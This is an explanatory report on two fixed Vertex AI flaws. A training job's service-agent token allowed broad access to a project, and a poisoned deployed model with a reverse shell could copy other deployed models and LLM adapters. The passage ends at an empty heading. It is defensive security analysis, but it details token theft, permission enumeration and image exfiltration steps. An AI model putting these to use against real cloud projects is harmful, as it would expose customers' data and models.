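# Privilege escalation and model exfiltration in Google Vertex AI custom jobs

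## How Vertex AI runs customers' code, and under which identity

On 12 November 2024, Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty of Unit 42, the threat-research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported two security flaws in Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for training and running machine-learning models. *ModeLeak* describes how someone with permission to start training jobs could use one to read stored files and databases throughout a customer's project, including data that the person had no right to see. This flaw (the custom-job finding) allowed privilege escalation, which means gaining more access than one's account should give. *ModeLeak* also describes how a poisoned model, once a customer had deployed it, could copy the other models deployed from the same project, along with the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to large language models. This second flaw (the deployed-model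 finding) allowed exfiltration, which means copying data to a place that its owner does not control. Unit 42 says Google has since fixed both flaws.

Both flaws depend on an arrangement common to managed cloud services. The customer supplies code, and Google runs it in projects that Google controls, under an account that Google created. Most of the details of each attack concern where a piece of code runs and which account it runs under.

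Google introduced Vertex AI in May 2021, according to The Hacker News (2024). Customers use it to train their own models, adapt existing ones, and use the results in other software, without managing servers. On 22 April 2026, Google presented Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform as the evolution of Vertex AI and announced that all Vertex AI services would from then on be delivered through it (Gerstenhaber and Bachman, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*). A search for the old name now brings up "Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI)" (Campus Technology, 2026, *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*). Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* uses the new name in its headings but keeps the old one in many role descriptions. The security research also uses the old name, so this report does too.

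### From training data to an endpoint

Google Cloud sorts everything a customer owns into projects. A project holds resources such as files, databases and models, and it marks the area over which most permissions apply. The customer project is the customer's own: it holds the training data and the model registry, which is the catalogue of the customer's models. (Unit 42 calls it the source project, or sometimes the origin project.)

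Vertex AI does the heavy computing in tenant projects. Google owns each tenant project, dedicates it to one customer project, and runs that customer's jobs or models there. Customers see the results but seldom the tenant project itself. In the conference talk *The Good, The Bad, and The Vulnerable*, Balassiano and Shaty (2025) described tenant projects as a hidden layer behind several managed Google services, including the database service Cloud SQL.

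Suppose a bank wants a model that flags fraudulent card payments. The work then moves between projects as follows.

1. The payment records sit in the customer project, either as files in Cloud Storage, which groups files into buckets, or as tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, which groups tables into datasets.
2. A data scientist at the bank starts a custom job, a training job that runs code or a container supplied by the customer. The job runs in a tenant project and fetches the payment records from the customer project. Often it forms one step of a longer workflow in Vertex AI Pipelines, a service that chains such steps together. In that case, Unit 42 found, the tuning process has one tenant project and the custom jobs run in a different one.
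3. When training ends, the new model appears in the model registry, back in the customer project.
4. The data scientist deploys the model to an endpoint, the address at which a deployed model answers prediction requests. Vertex AI places copies of the model's files and of the software that runs it in yet another tenant project, and starts a serving container there. The serving container loads the model and computes its predictions.
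5. The bank's payment software sends each new transaction to the endpoint and receives a fraud score.

So one model can pass through three tenant projects besides the customer project. Balassiano and Shaty worked out this layout using the access their attacks gave them. Some of the models in their screenshots date from December 2023, and Google may have changed the layout since.

The training job's account needs permissions in the customer project because the data is there. The serving container doesn't need that access, since Vertex AI has already copied the model into a tenant project. That tenant project also holds copies of every other model the customer has deployed. Excessive permissions lead to damage in the customer project in the custom-job finding, and in the tenant project in the deployed-model finding.

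### Permissions, roles and accounts

Google Cloud controls access through Identity and Access Management (IAM). An IAM permission is the right to do one thing to one type of resource. For example, `aiplatform.customJobs.create` is the right to start custom jobs, and `storage.objects.get` is the right to read a stored file. Administrators grant permissions in bundles, called roles, to a person, a group or an account.

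Google supplies many ready-made roles. The oldest and broadest are Owner, Editor and Viewer, which apply across all Google Cloud services. Customers can also create custom roles, which Google Cloud recommends because the ready-made ones often include more permissions than their holders need. For example, an application that only queries an endpoint needs only a role with a single permission, which doesn't let it reconfigure or delete the endpoint.

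A role applies to every resource of the relevant type within the scope where an administrator grants it. For most Vertex AI resources, that scope must be a whole project or something larger, such as a folder of projects. Administrators can grant roles on individual resources only for a few types, such as endpoints. So if one team member registers a model, every other authorised user in the project can change or delete it. Two teams that want to keep their models from each other will usually need separate projects.

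A service account is an identity used by software instead of a person. It has an email address, and administrators grant it roles as they would to a person. A service agent is a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can act on a customer's resources. When Google creates a service agent, it also grants it a ready-made role on the customer's project. The customer doesn't have to do anything and may not notice the grant, because the console page that lists who holds which role shows these grants only after the administrator ticks a box.

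Vertex AI has several service agents for different functions, such as notebooks or document retrieval. The custom-job finding centres on the Custom Code Service Agent. Custom training code runs under this agent unless the customer names another account. The agent is normally created when someone first runs custom training code in the project.

### How running code proves who it is

An unattended training job cannot prove its identity by logging in as a person would, so Google Cloud gives it credentials another way.

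Code running on a Google Cloud machine can query a metadata server, a local service at a fixed internal address, for information about the machine and for an access token for the service account attached to the machine. Anyone who holds the token can act as that service account until the token expires, by default after about an hour. The code sends the token with each request to Cloud Storage, BigQuery or another service. The receiving service identifies the account from the token and carries out the request only if the account has the necessary permission.

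Programmers see almost none of this. A notebook in *Training Models in Vertex AI* connects to Cloud Storage with one call and no arguments, because Google's library automatically fetches the project's name and a token from the metadata server. The same call on a laptop fails until the user logs in.

This improves security because there is no permanent key file that someone could accidentally publish with their code. However, the metadata server provides a token to any code on the machine that can reach it, including code an attacker has added. The attacker can usually copy that token and use it from another machine until it expires.

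The identity's permissions set one limit on what a token can do. A second limit comes from its OAuth scopes. OAuth is a widely used standard for delegated access, and an OAuth scope is a limit written into an access token on which Google services it can be used with, whatever permissions the identity holds. A request succeeds only if both limits allow it:

*what a token can do = what the identity may do ∩ what the token's scopes cover*

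The symbol ∩ means the overlap of the two. A scope can therefore take power away from a token but never add any.

For example, Vertex AI customers sometimes keep training data in Google Sheets and read it through BigQuery. Google Cloud instructs them to share the spreadsheet with the email address of Vertex AI's service account, which gives the account permission to open the file. But a token for that account still cannot open it if the token's only scope is Cloud Storage. Another, very broad scope covers Google Cloud services in general. Within Google Cloud, a token with that scope is in practice limited only by the identity's permissions, but the scope does not cover a user's Gmail or Drive.

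For the same reason, an account's permissions are only an upper bound on what a thief could do with its token. The token's scopes can limit its access further.

### Containers, images and clusters

Training code and serving code both run in containers. A container is a running program together with the libraries and settings it needs, separated from other programs on the same machine. It starts from an image, which is a set of files that contains the program, libraries and settings. The machine downloads the image from a repository before starting the container. For both training and serving, customers can choose an image that Google has built or supply their own.

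A model in Vertex AI therefore specifies code to run as well as learned values. When Unit 42 exported a model from the registry, the export contained the learned values and a small configuration file naming the image to run. Anyone who deploys the model runs that image. Deploying a model downloaded from a public site is closer to installing a program, though the data scientist who does it may think of the model as data.

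Vertex AI runs serving containers on Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over many machines and restarts them when they fail. A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines managed together. Containers run in pods, each of which holds one container or a few that belong together. A namespace is a named section of a cluster, used to manage one set of pods separately from another. This separation depends on permissions, and an account allowed to list pods across the whole cluster can see the pods in every namespace. In Unit 42's test, the tenant project for serving contained three clusters, and the researchers' own model ran in one of them, in a namespace named "prediction".

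Kubernetes has its own accounts and permissions, separate from Google Cloud's. Google's Workload Identity Federation connects the two systems, so one identity can have rights in both. Unit 42 used this connection to get from the serving container's Google Cloud account to information about the clusters.

### Whose identity a job or model has

Google's rule is that a running job or model acts under a resource identity, which differs from the identity of the person who created it. The resource identity's permissions, not the creator's, determine which data the job or model can reach.

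Google Cloud gives long-running work as the reason for this rule. A training job may run for days, and an endpoint may answer requests for years, long after the person who set it up has logged off or left the company. But the rule can also give users access to data they aren't allowed to read themselves. Suppose an analyst at the bank is allowed to start custom jobs but not to read the bucket with the payroll files. If a custom job's resource identity can read that bucket, so can any code the analyst puts into the job. IAM checks the analyst's permissions when the job starts, and after that it checks only the resource identity's permissions.

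That is Google's current wording of the rule. After later research by Unit 42, Google revised its documentation to state explicitly how Vertex AI uses resources, accounts and agents, so customers in 2024 may have had less guidance.

Which identity a container gets depends on its job. Google Cloud gives these defaults, which a customer can override by naming a service account of its own:

| Container | Default identity | Access that Google documents |
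|---|---|---|
| Training container, in a custom job | Custom Code Service Agent | Broad access to the customer project, including Cloud Storage and BigQuery |
| Serving container, for a custom-trained model | A service account that Vertex AI manages, separate from the service agents | Read access to the model files that Vertex AI provides to the container |

The serving account had more permissions than the last cell might suggest. Google tells developers not to rely on the account for any other permissions, and adds that customers cannot change the ones it has. This guidance leaves open whether the account has further permissions, and Unit 42 found that it could read other models' files and images in the tenant project.

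Google's general description of service agents understates what the training account's role allows. In its overview, Google Cloud says a service agent's permissions can include read-only access to all the Cloud Storage and BigQuery data in a project. The Custom Code Service Agent role also lets code create, change and delete stored files, and alter the contents of BigQuery tables. Google acknowledges this broader access in its description of the role, where it calls the permission to create custom jobs "highly privileged" and compares its effect to editor-level access to Cloud Storage, BigQuery and the other services active in the project.

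## How a custom training job gained the service agent's access

The custom-job attack starts with one permission, `aiplatform.customJobs.create`. The attacker could be a dishonest employee or an outsider using an employee's stolen login. Many members of a machine-learning team may have the permission, because Google Cloud includes it in the predefined Vertex AI roles for administrators and editors. The service agent for notebooks has it too. An administrator who saw only the permission's name would expect it to give control over training jobs but no access to data.

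### From the container to the token

Custom jobs run code that the customer supplies, so the attacker does not have to break in to run code. Unit 42 describes supplying it either by adding commands to the job's configuration or by building a container image. The researchers built an image that opened a reverse shell, a program that connects to a computer the attacker controls and runs the commands the attacker types. This let them explore the machine step by step without deciding in advance what the job should do.

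Vertex AI started the container in a tenant project, on a virtual machine (a simulated computer on shared hardware) that Google controls. The researchers checked their identity there and found they were acting as the customer project's Custom Code Service Agent. The agent's email address contains the customer's project number, so each customer project has its own agent. The role Google grants this agent covers that one project. Unit 42 does not report reaching any other customer's data.

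Next, the researchers obtained an access token for the agent from the metadata server. A legitimate training job makes the same request when it fetches its data, so the request alone doesn't indicate an attack. With the token, they could send requests to Cloud Storage and BigQuery as the agent. The job was running in Google's project and the data was in the customer's, but the agent's permissions applied in the customer's project no matter where a request came from.

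Together, these steps let someone with few permissions direct an identity that has many, even though none of the steps requires broken software. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

### What the agent could do in the customer project

According to Unit 42, the service agent could list all service accounts in the customer project, create, delete, read and write all storage buckets, and access all BigQuery tables. The researchers say they could list, read and export data from buckets and datasets that should have been closed to them. They support this with a screenshot of the agent's permissions, which also include the right to create BigQuery datasets.

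An attacker who can write and delete data can tamper with it as well as steal it. In the earlier bank example, the attacker could relabel some fraudulent card payments as honest, and the next fraud model trained on those records would learn to let similar payments through. Unit 42 does not describe altering any data, but the permissions it lists would allow this.

The screenshot shows that the agent also held the `iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken` permission, so an attacker could use the list of service accounts to choose targets. Anyone with this permission on a service account can ask IAM for an access token for that account and then act as the account. Because the agent's role applies to the whole project, the permission covers every service account that belongs to the project. If one of those accounts could administer the project, an attacker with the agent's token could in principle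 become an administrator in two steps. Service accounts can also hold roles in other projects, so the attacker could gain access outside the customer project too.

Unit 42 shows that the agent held this permission, but its description of the attack does not show anyone using it and mentions no second service account. The step would have worked only if the token's scopes allowed it, and Unit 42 did not publish them. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), from the security company XM Cyber, reports that a token for the same agent, taken from another part of Vertex AI, had scopes that blocked IAM operations but allowed reading and writing in Cloud Storage and BigQuery. If the token in Unit 42's test had the same limits, the permission could not have been used to reach other accounts.

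The same doubt applies to listing the service accounts, which is also an IAM operation. Unit 42 mentions it among the account's permissions, so the researchers may have inferred it without trying it. The claims about Cloud Storage and BigQuery are better supported, because the researchers describe access to data there and the later test showed that the token's scopes allowed it.

### The escalation as sets

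A permission can be written as a pair: an action, and the thing it applies to. "Read the payroll bucket" is one such pair, and "delete from the payroll bucket" is another. Three sets of pairs then describe the attack:

- *L* is everything the launcher of the job may do with their own account.
- *A* is everything the agent may do.
- *S* is everything the token's scopes cover.

The launcher can use their own account and the agent's token side by side. Their reach is therefore:

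*reach = L ∪ (A ∩ S)*

The symbol ∪ joins two sets, and ∩ again means their overlap. The gain is the part of this reach that the launcher lacked before:

*gain = (A ∩ S) \ L*

The symbol \ means "leaving out". If the gain is empty, the attacker has learned how to use another identity but has not escalated their privileges.

SC Media's news report on the findings compared the agent's access with the access needed to launch a job. That comparison explains why the agent looks over-privileged, but how much a launcher gains also depends on the access they already have. A project owner, who already has nearly all of the agent's access, would gain little or nothing, while a junior employee with access to one bucket would gain a great deal. The flaw therefore matters most to customers who carefully limit what each employee can read.

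After an administrator takes a permission away from a user, the user can still use a custom job to get any of the lost access that is also in *A ∩ S*. The administrator can close this route by taking away the right to start custom jobs or by changing what the job's identity can do.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank hires a junior data scientist, Mira, and lets her start custom jobs. The project has three buckets, one each for experiments, card payments and payroll files, and two BigQuery datasets, one for practice and one for customer records. Mira can do as she likes in the practice dataset. She can read the card payments but not change them, and she has no access to the payroll files or the customer records.

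The token's scopes in this example cover both Cloud Storage and BigQuery. For brevity, the table omits permissions such as creating new buckets.

| Resource | Mira's own permissions | Agent's permissions | Mira's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments bucket | Read, write, delete | Read, write, delete | None |
| Card-payments bucket | Read | Read, write, delete | Write, delete |
| Payroll bucket | None | Read, write, delete | Read, write, delete |
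| Practice dataset | Read, alter, delete tables | Read, alter | None |
| Customer-records dataset | None | Read, alter | Read, alter |

Mira starts with 7 permissions. The agent has 13, including 6 that she already has, so she gains 7 and ends up with 14. The only one of the 14 that the agent lacks is permission to delete tables in the practice dataset, which she still has through her own account.

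Mira does not need to know beforehand that the payroll bucket exists, because the agent can list the project's buckets. If the bank logs who reads the payroll files, the log will show the agent's address. To trace the access to Mira, an investigator would have to connect it with the custom job she started.

Suppose that, as a precaution, the bank takes away Mira's permission to read the card payments. This leaves her with 6 permissions of her own, but her gain rises to 8, so her reach is still 14 and she can still read the payments.

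The set *A* can also grow. Google Cloud tells customers to grant a service agent additional roles when it needs resources that its standard role does not cover, such as a bucket in a different project. If the bank gave the Custom Code Service Agent access to an insurance subsidiary's claims files for a single training run and never withdrew it, every later custom job under that agent could read those files. Mira's gain would then include data from a project in which her account has no permissions.

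### Google's internal image repositories

The researchers also obtained the machine's start-up script, which a new virtual machine runs to set itself up. Unit 42 calls it the user-data script. It showed them how Google created the machine and contained details of Google's internal container-image repositories. They used those details to download images from the repositories that their original service account had no permission to download.

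The first part of the finding exposed the customer's data to one of the customer's own users, and the second part exposed Google's software to a customer.

This second result probably depended on separate access that Google had given the agent, either directly or as part of a larger group of accounts. The agent's role in the customer project currently includes permission to download images, but a role granted on that project cannot open repositories in one of Google's projects. Some separate access would be unsurprising, because a training machine may need Google's own software before it can run a job. Unit 42 does not identify the images or describe their contents, so they may have been routine components of a training machine or something more sensitive.

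The researchers acknowledge that they "could not understand the extent of the vulnerability that we discovered". They explain that permissions on these images apply to a whole repository, so being able to download from one repository didn't show whether they could download from another. To measure the full reach, they would have needed to know the name of every internal repository and test each one.

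Unit 42 reports downloading container images, but nothing in its published account suggests that it could also replace them. Replacing an image would be much more serious, since Google might then run the attacker's code on other customers' machines. Container images can reveal how a provider's systems work, and they sometimes contain passwords or keys that a developer left in by mistake, but Unit 42 does not say that it found any.

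### The role's permissions then and now

Google publishes the permissions in the Custom Code Service Agent's role, so readers can see how much of the access from Unit 42's test remains. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* lists the permissions as of December 2025, and the current version of the page, which has a newer title, lists them as of July 2026.

| Area | Unit 42's account, November 2024 | Role in December 2025 | Role in July 2026 |
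|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Storage | Create, delete, read and write all buckets | Create and delete buckets; create, read, change and delete files | Same |
| BigQuery | Access all tables; create datasets | Create datasets; create, read, export and alter tables | Same |
| Service accounts | List them; permission to obtain their tokens | List them; permissions to obtain their tokens and sign data as them | Same |
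| Logs | Not mentioned | Write entries | Write entries; open log views |

Every permission that Unit 42 named was still in the role in July 2026, more than a year and a half after its report, so whatever Google fixed, it did not permanently remove them. A custom job running under the default agent therefore still has an identity with permission to read and change data throughout the project. The list of permissions doesn't show whether the attack still works in full, because it leaves out the token's scopes and any checks that Google makes elsewhere.

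Other permissions in the list can also let the agent act as other accounts. `signBlob` and `signJwt` let it sign data on behalf of a service account, and other systems may accept the signature as proof that the account sent the data. `implicitDelegation` lets it obtain a token for one account through another. As with `getAccessToken`, the stolen token's scopes may prevent a thief from using any of these permissions.

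The role also lets the agent export the customer's models from the registry, delete them and deploy them to endpoints, and it lets the agent start more custom jobs. An attacker who gains the agent's access through a custom job can therefore reach the customer's trained models without using the deployed-model finding.

The current role cannot delete a BigQuery table, although it can overwrite its contents. It also cannot change who may access a bucket, so an attacker could copy the files out of the payroll bucket but could not use this role to give their own account lasting access to it.

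Google's general statement that service agents have "read-only" access understates this role. In the example, a read-only agent would add 2 permissions to Mira's own, reading the payroll files and reading the customer records, but the actual role adds 7. The document retrieval agent, described on the same page, comes closer to Google's statement because its access to stored files is read-only, but it can still alter BigQuery tables.

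In December 2025, Google Cloud described the role in one sentence, as giving custom code "the proper permissions". The description did not warn that the right to create custom jobs is highly privileged, although Unit 42 had shown thirteen months earlier what a person could do with that right. Google had added the warning by July 2026, but it is among long lists of permissions, and the page's general explanation of service agents still includes the "read-only" statement.

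## How one deployed model could copy the others

The serving container's account has access to the tenant project. In Unit 42's test, that access was read-only, which was enough to copy every model the customer had deployed. Tightening the roles of Vertex AI's service agents would not have prevented this because, according to Google Cloud, those roles don't affect what a serving container can do.

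### Getting code into a serving container

The researchers started with a harmless model they had trained in their own test project. Vertex AI lets customers export some types of model to a storage bucket to run on other machines. Google Cloud's *Export AutoML tabular models*, a guide to models that Google's AutoML tool trains automatically on tables, directs customers to the exported configuration file, `environment.json`, to find out which server image to download.

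The researchers replaced the image with one of their own that opened a reverse shell, as they had done in the custom job. They imported the altered model into the registry and deployed it to an endpoint. Once Vertex AI started the serving container, they could run commands inside it.

Up to this point Vertex AI had worked as designed, since customers may supply their own images. According to Google Cloud's *Import models to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, importing a model requires only the predefined role for ordinary users of the platform. Google Cloud's *Custom container requirements for inference* lists the conditions a custom image must meet, such as running a web server that responds to prediction requests and regular health checks. An image can meet these conditions while running other code, so correct predictions are not evidence that it is harmless.

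The shell ran as a service account called custom-online-prediction, the serving container's default identity.

### Working out the account's permissions

The quickest way to learn what an account may do is to read the project's access policy, which lists who holds which role. The researchers tried this in the tenant project, but the account had no permission to read the policy.

They used a method called `testIamPermissions` instead. A caller submits a list of permissions and gets back the ones it holds. For example, an account that can view a project but not delete it could submit both permissions and would get back only the first. Google Cloud's *Test permissions for custom user interfaces* presents the method as a tool for developers of graphical interfaces. Google's console uses it to determine which functions to show each user. Calling it requires no IAM role, since it reveals only the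 caller's own permissions.

An attacker who submits enough permission names can therefore work out an account's access without seeing the policy. The researchers did this and found that custom-online-prediction had read-only permissions. Because they had asked about the whole tenant project, each read permission would have covered all of the project's clusters, repositories or buckets, including those unrelated to their own model.

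### From Google Cloud into Kubernetes

The researchers listed the tenant project's resources and found three Kubernetes clusters. Their model ran in the third. To look inside, they asked Google Cloud for cluster credentials, the connection details a program needs to reach a cluster and prove whose account it is using.

An account needs one permission to connect to a cluster and others to do anything there. The permission `container.clusters.get`, Google Cloud explains, lets an account authenticate to the clusters in a project without authorising any action inside them. Google's managed Kubernetes service makes that second decision separately. It first looks for a rule in Kubernetes' own permission system, and if it finds none, it checks the account's IAM permissions. Either is enough:

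*what an account may do in a cluster = what Kubernetes allows ∪ what IAM allows*

The account may therefore be able to read a cluster's contents even if nobody has given it a role in Kubernetes.

According to Google Cloud, an IAM role applies to all the clusters in a project, whereas Kubernetes' own rules can limit access to a single namespace. If Google gave the serving account its read access through IAM, that access also covered the two clusters where the researchers' model was not running.

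Unit 42 attributes the move into Kubernetes to Workload Identity Federation, but Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes access that runs mainly the other way, from Kubernetes to Google Cloud. Every pod in GKE (Google Kubernetes Engine, the managed Kubernetes service) runs under a Kubernetes service account, which an administrator can link to a Google Cloud service account. When code in the pod requests an access token, a metadata server on the machine intercepts the request, identifies the pod's Kubernetes account, and returns a token for the linked Google Cloud account.

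When the researchers examined custom-online-prediction, they found Kubernetes service accounts linked to it, and they concluded that their container was most likely running as one called "default-serving" in the "prediction" namespace. Federation therefore probably gave the container its Google Cloud identity, and that identity's IAM permissions probably let the researchers read the clusters. If so, removing the link would not by itself have protected the clusters from someone who already had a token for that identity.

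The researchers also inferred from the links that the account had access to the other clusters. Within a project, all clusters that use federation share one pool of identities. If Kubernetes accounts in two clusters have the same name and their namespaces also have the same name, IAM treats them as one account. Google Cloud therefore warns customers that they must be able to trust every cluster in the pool. In a Vertex AI tenant project, Google sets up the clusters, but some of the code running in them comes from customers.

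With the credentials, the researchers could list namespaces, pods, containers and service accounts. Their attempts to create, update and delete things in the cluster, attach to running containers, and execute commands all failed for lack of permission. The Hacker News overstated the finding when it wrote that the credentials could be used to "run arbitrary kubectl commands" (kubectl is the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes). In the earlier bank example, an attacker with this access could not have switched off the fraud model or made it approve payments with stolen cards.

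The attacker could still have learned where to find the model, because each pod's entry includes the full address of the image it runs.

### Copying the container images

The first two images the researchers found this way were their own. They had deployed their malicious image more than once, and two pods in the "prediction" namespace were running two versions of it. The addresses showed that Vertex AI had copied each version into its own repository in the tenant project, which Unit 42 reports Google does automatically for every new deployment. The researchers' shell belonged to only one of the deployments, so they now knew that one deployment could see another.

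The image's address ended in the label "latest", which the download request did not accept as a version, so the researchers looked up the image's digest, an identifier for one exact version. Their container had no permission to start other containers and no connection to the Docker software that might have fetched the image, so they used another container tool with the serving account's access token to download the images from outside the container. They then saved the images as archive files, which they could move to other machines and load there.

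Code in a deployed model can normally request a new token when the old one expires, so an attacker's access could last as long as the endpoint kept running.

The researchers next switched to cluster 2. It had no "prediction" namespace and ran mostly standard Kubernetes software, but they found one image with "prediction-server" in its name. They searched for the same words in cluster 1 and found two more. These images belonged to models that other teams had deployed from the same customer project, and the account could download them too. Unit 42 says it had access to the images of all the models deployed from the project. The project was Unit 42's own, so the finding shows access across deployments within one project but not access to another company's models.

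Each deployment had its own repository in Artifact Registry, the service that stores the images, but one account could read them all. Separate repositories protect their contents only if each deployment's account can read just its own. Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* describes permissions that apply to a single repository, which make this restriction possible.

How much an attacker learns from a stolen image depends on how its owner packaged the model. Google lets customers build the learned values into the image or keep them in Cloud Storage, in which case the image contains only software and the container loads the values when it starts. All three prediction-server images had the same version label, apparently a date and time in November 2023, so they may have been copies of one standard server program. If so, the images alone would have revealed little about what the other teams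 had trained. The researchers make a similar distinction, writing that they had the images first and the models only after searching the storage buckets.

### Copying model files and adapters

When a customer registers a model whose files are in Cloud Storage, Vertex AI copies the files into a bucket it manages. It gives the serving container the address of this copy, and the container reads the copy when it starts. The serving account therefore needs read access to at least one such bucket.

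In Unit 42's test, the researchers could list every bucket in the tenant project and copy the contents. The buckets that held models had names beginning with "caip" and contained folders laid out much like those of an exported model. The researchers concluded that they had every model deployed to an endpoint from the project.

Google could have granted narrower access. When a customer names its own service account for a deployment, Vertex AI automatically lets that account read the bucket that holds the copy of the model, and Google Cloud's documentation mentions no other bucket.

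Unit 42's claim covers only deployed models. According to Google's current documentation, Vertex AI makes the copy when the customer registers the model, which can be long before anyone deploys it. So the buckets might also have held models that had never been deployed, but Unit 42 does not report finding any.

An attacker who copied an ordinary model gained something that an authorised employee could often export anyway, but large language models were different. When a customer fine-tunes one in Vertex AI, the platform uses the customer's data to train an adapter, which it adds to the existing model. Unit 42 published a screenshot of a model tuned this way. The export button was disabled, so even the model's owner could not download it from the console.

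The adapter files were nevertheless in the tenant project's buckets, where custom-online-prediction could read them. The disabled button blocked one way of requesting the model but did not affect who could read the bucket. A malicious model could therefore copy files that the customer's own staff could not get from the console.

Unit 42's example is a file called `adapter.txt`, which contains numerical weights, not readable text. An attacker could use such a file to reproduce the customer's tuning. Unit 42 also writes that it could export "LLM models", but its evidence consists of the adapter files and does not show that the buckets contained the underlying large language model. An attacker might therefore have to obtain that model some other way.

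The two routes complement each other. Suppose the bank has deployed three models from one project and then deploys a poisoned fourth. The table shows what the poisoned model could copy, depending on how the bank packaged the first three.

| Bank's model | From its image | From its storage bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud model on Google's standard server | Server software | Learned values |
| Loan-pricing model, built into the bank's own image | The bank's software and the learned values | Nothing, if the bank supplied no separate files |
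| Language model tuned to answer customers' letters | Unit 42 does not describe such an image | Adapter |

The researchers downloaded the images and files, so the token they used must have had scopes that covered those services. This makes the evidence for copying stronger than the evidence for some of the permissions in the custom-job finding, where the token's scopes might have blocked actions that the account's role allowed.

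### Matching the files to named models

The folder paths in the buckets contained long numbers instead of the names the researchers' colleagues had given their models. To find out which model a folder belonged to, the researchers used the numbers Vertex AI assigns. A model gets one number in the registry and a new one, the deployed model ID, each time someone deploys it.

One of the storage paths contained the number 3091243956143390720. The researchers found an endpoint that listed the same number as a deployed model ID. The endpoint's record also gave the model's registry ID, which they used to find the model and its name in the customer project.

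This check confirmed that the copied files came from models in the customer's own registry and were not, for example, samples that Google had placed in the tenant project.

Unit 42 does not say which account it used to look up the endpoints and the registry, which belong to the customer project. If custom-online-prediction could not read them, an outside attacker would have the models' files but not their names. That would offer little protection, because the names of a model's inputs or the categories it predicts may reveal what it is for.

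### From the test project to a poisoned public model

Unit 42's test most closely resembles an attack by an insider, or by someone using an insider's login. In the test, someone with permission to import and deploy models imported and deployed one, and could then copy models that other teams had deployed. Unit 42 warns that permission to deploy a model "might seem harmless" but could give access to all the others.

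In the attack that Unit 42 emphasises, the attacker doesn't need a login. An outsider publishes a poisoned model, and an unsuspecting employee brings it into the company. Unit 42 describes five steps but carried out only some of them.

| Step in the scenario | What happened in the test |
|---|---|
| 1. An attacker prepares a poisoned model and uploads it to a public repository | The researchers prepared the model; they do not report publishing it |
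| 2. A data engineer downloads the model and imports it | The researchers imported it themselves, knowing what it contained |
| 3. Someone deploys the model, which gives the attacker access | Demonstrated |
| 4. The attacker downloads the images of the other models | Demonstrated |
| 5. The attacker downloads the trained models and the adapters | Demonstrated |

In the test, the malicious code was in the container image, so the second step works only if the person importing the model specifies that image. For a model that AutoML has trained on tables, Google tells users to enter the address of its own server image. A data engineer who followed those instructions would import the attacker's model parameters but run Google's software, and the reverse shell would not open.

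The attacker would therefore have to persuade the engineer to use the malicious image as well. The image would have to be in Artifact Registry, in the same region as the model, and Vertex AI would need permission to download it. The attacker could publish the image there and include its address in the model's setup instructions, which a busy engineer might well follow. But the engineer would be agreeing to run a stranger's software, and a company that allowed only approved images could stop the attack at this point.

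Later research by Unit 42 found ways around this obstacle. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) examined Vertex AI's catalogue of ready-made models, from which customers can deploy models directly from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's name and the model's name. Some authors had deleted their accounts, but Vertex AI still offered their models, and anyone could register the abandoned account names. The researchers registered one, uploaded a model with a reverse shell under the old model's name, and had Vertex AI deploy it, which gave them access to the endpoint's container.

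A customer who deployed that model from the catalogue would not have had to choose an image and would have had little reason to be suspicious, since Google had marked the model as verified for deployment. The test therefore supports the first three steps of the scenario much better than the original test did, but it does not cover the other two. Saraf and Balassiano describe the environment they reached as "a dedicated container with a limited scope" and do not report copying any other model from it.

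The malicious code can also be in the model file. Python programs often save models in the pickle format, which can include instructions that run as soon as another program loads the file. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) used such a file with one of Google's prebuilt serving images. When the container loaded the model, the hidden code sent out an access token for custom-online-prediction, the same account as in the 2024 test. With that token, Hadad could read the files of other models deployed from the same project, including one complete model with its trained weights.

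Hadad's attack intercepted a customer's own model during upload and swapped it for a malicious one. The result also matters for models downloaded from public repositories, because a pickle file runs its code when a program loads it, wherever the file came from. A data engineer could choose Google's own image, as the instructions recommend, and still run an attacker's code.

Unit 42 has tested every technical part of the scenario, though never all five steps in a single attack. Because the researchers also acted as the customer in each test, their results show what a poisoned model could do once deployed, but not how often data engineers would deploy one without noticing.

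## What a stolen adapter gives its holder

Unit 42 warned that attackers with a customer's adapters could "replicate your custom tuning and optimizations" and expose sensitive information embedded in them. To replicate the tuning, attackers also need the model the adapter modifies. How much sensitive information they could extract depends on how much of the training data the adapter's weights retain.

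### How a small file changes a large model

A language model stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Full fine-tuning can adjust every number in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most widely used form of adapter, is much cheaper. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left each original matrix W unchanged and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product corrects it:

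*tuned matrix = W + BA*

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. BA has the same dimensions as W, but training has to set only r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16:

- W contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights.
- B and A together contain 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights.

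The adapter adds only one weight for every 128 in the matrix, or about 0.8%, but it can change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions.

*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) used rank-16 adapters for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. Each adapter modifies 252 of the model's matrices and has 43.6 million weights. At two bytes per weight, an adapter takes up about 87 megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model, so it is much easier to copy unnoticed.

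Google uses LoRA for at least some of its own tuning. Google Cloud says that reinforcement fine-tuning of its Gemini models, which rewards good answers, updates a LoRA adapter. It offers adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for supervised tuning, which uses example answers. These sizes are probably ranks. If so, even the largest adapter would be half the size of the one in the example above. But *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models*, an earlier Google Cloud white paper, links to a 2019 paper on a different kind of adapter, which inserts small layers between the existing ones.

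Unit 42 does not specify the format of the `adapter.txt` file it found or name the model it belonged to, so the file may not have been a LoRA adapter.

### Whether the thief can run it

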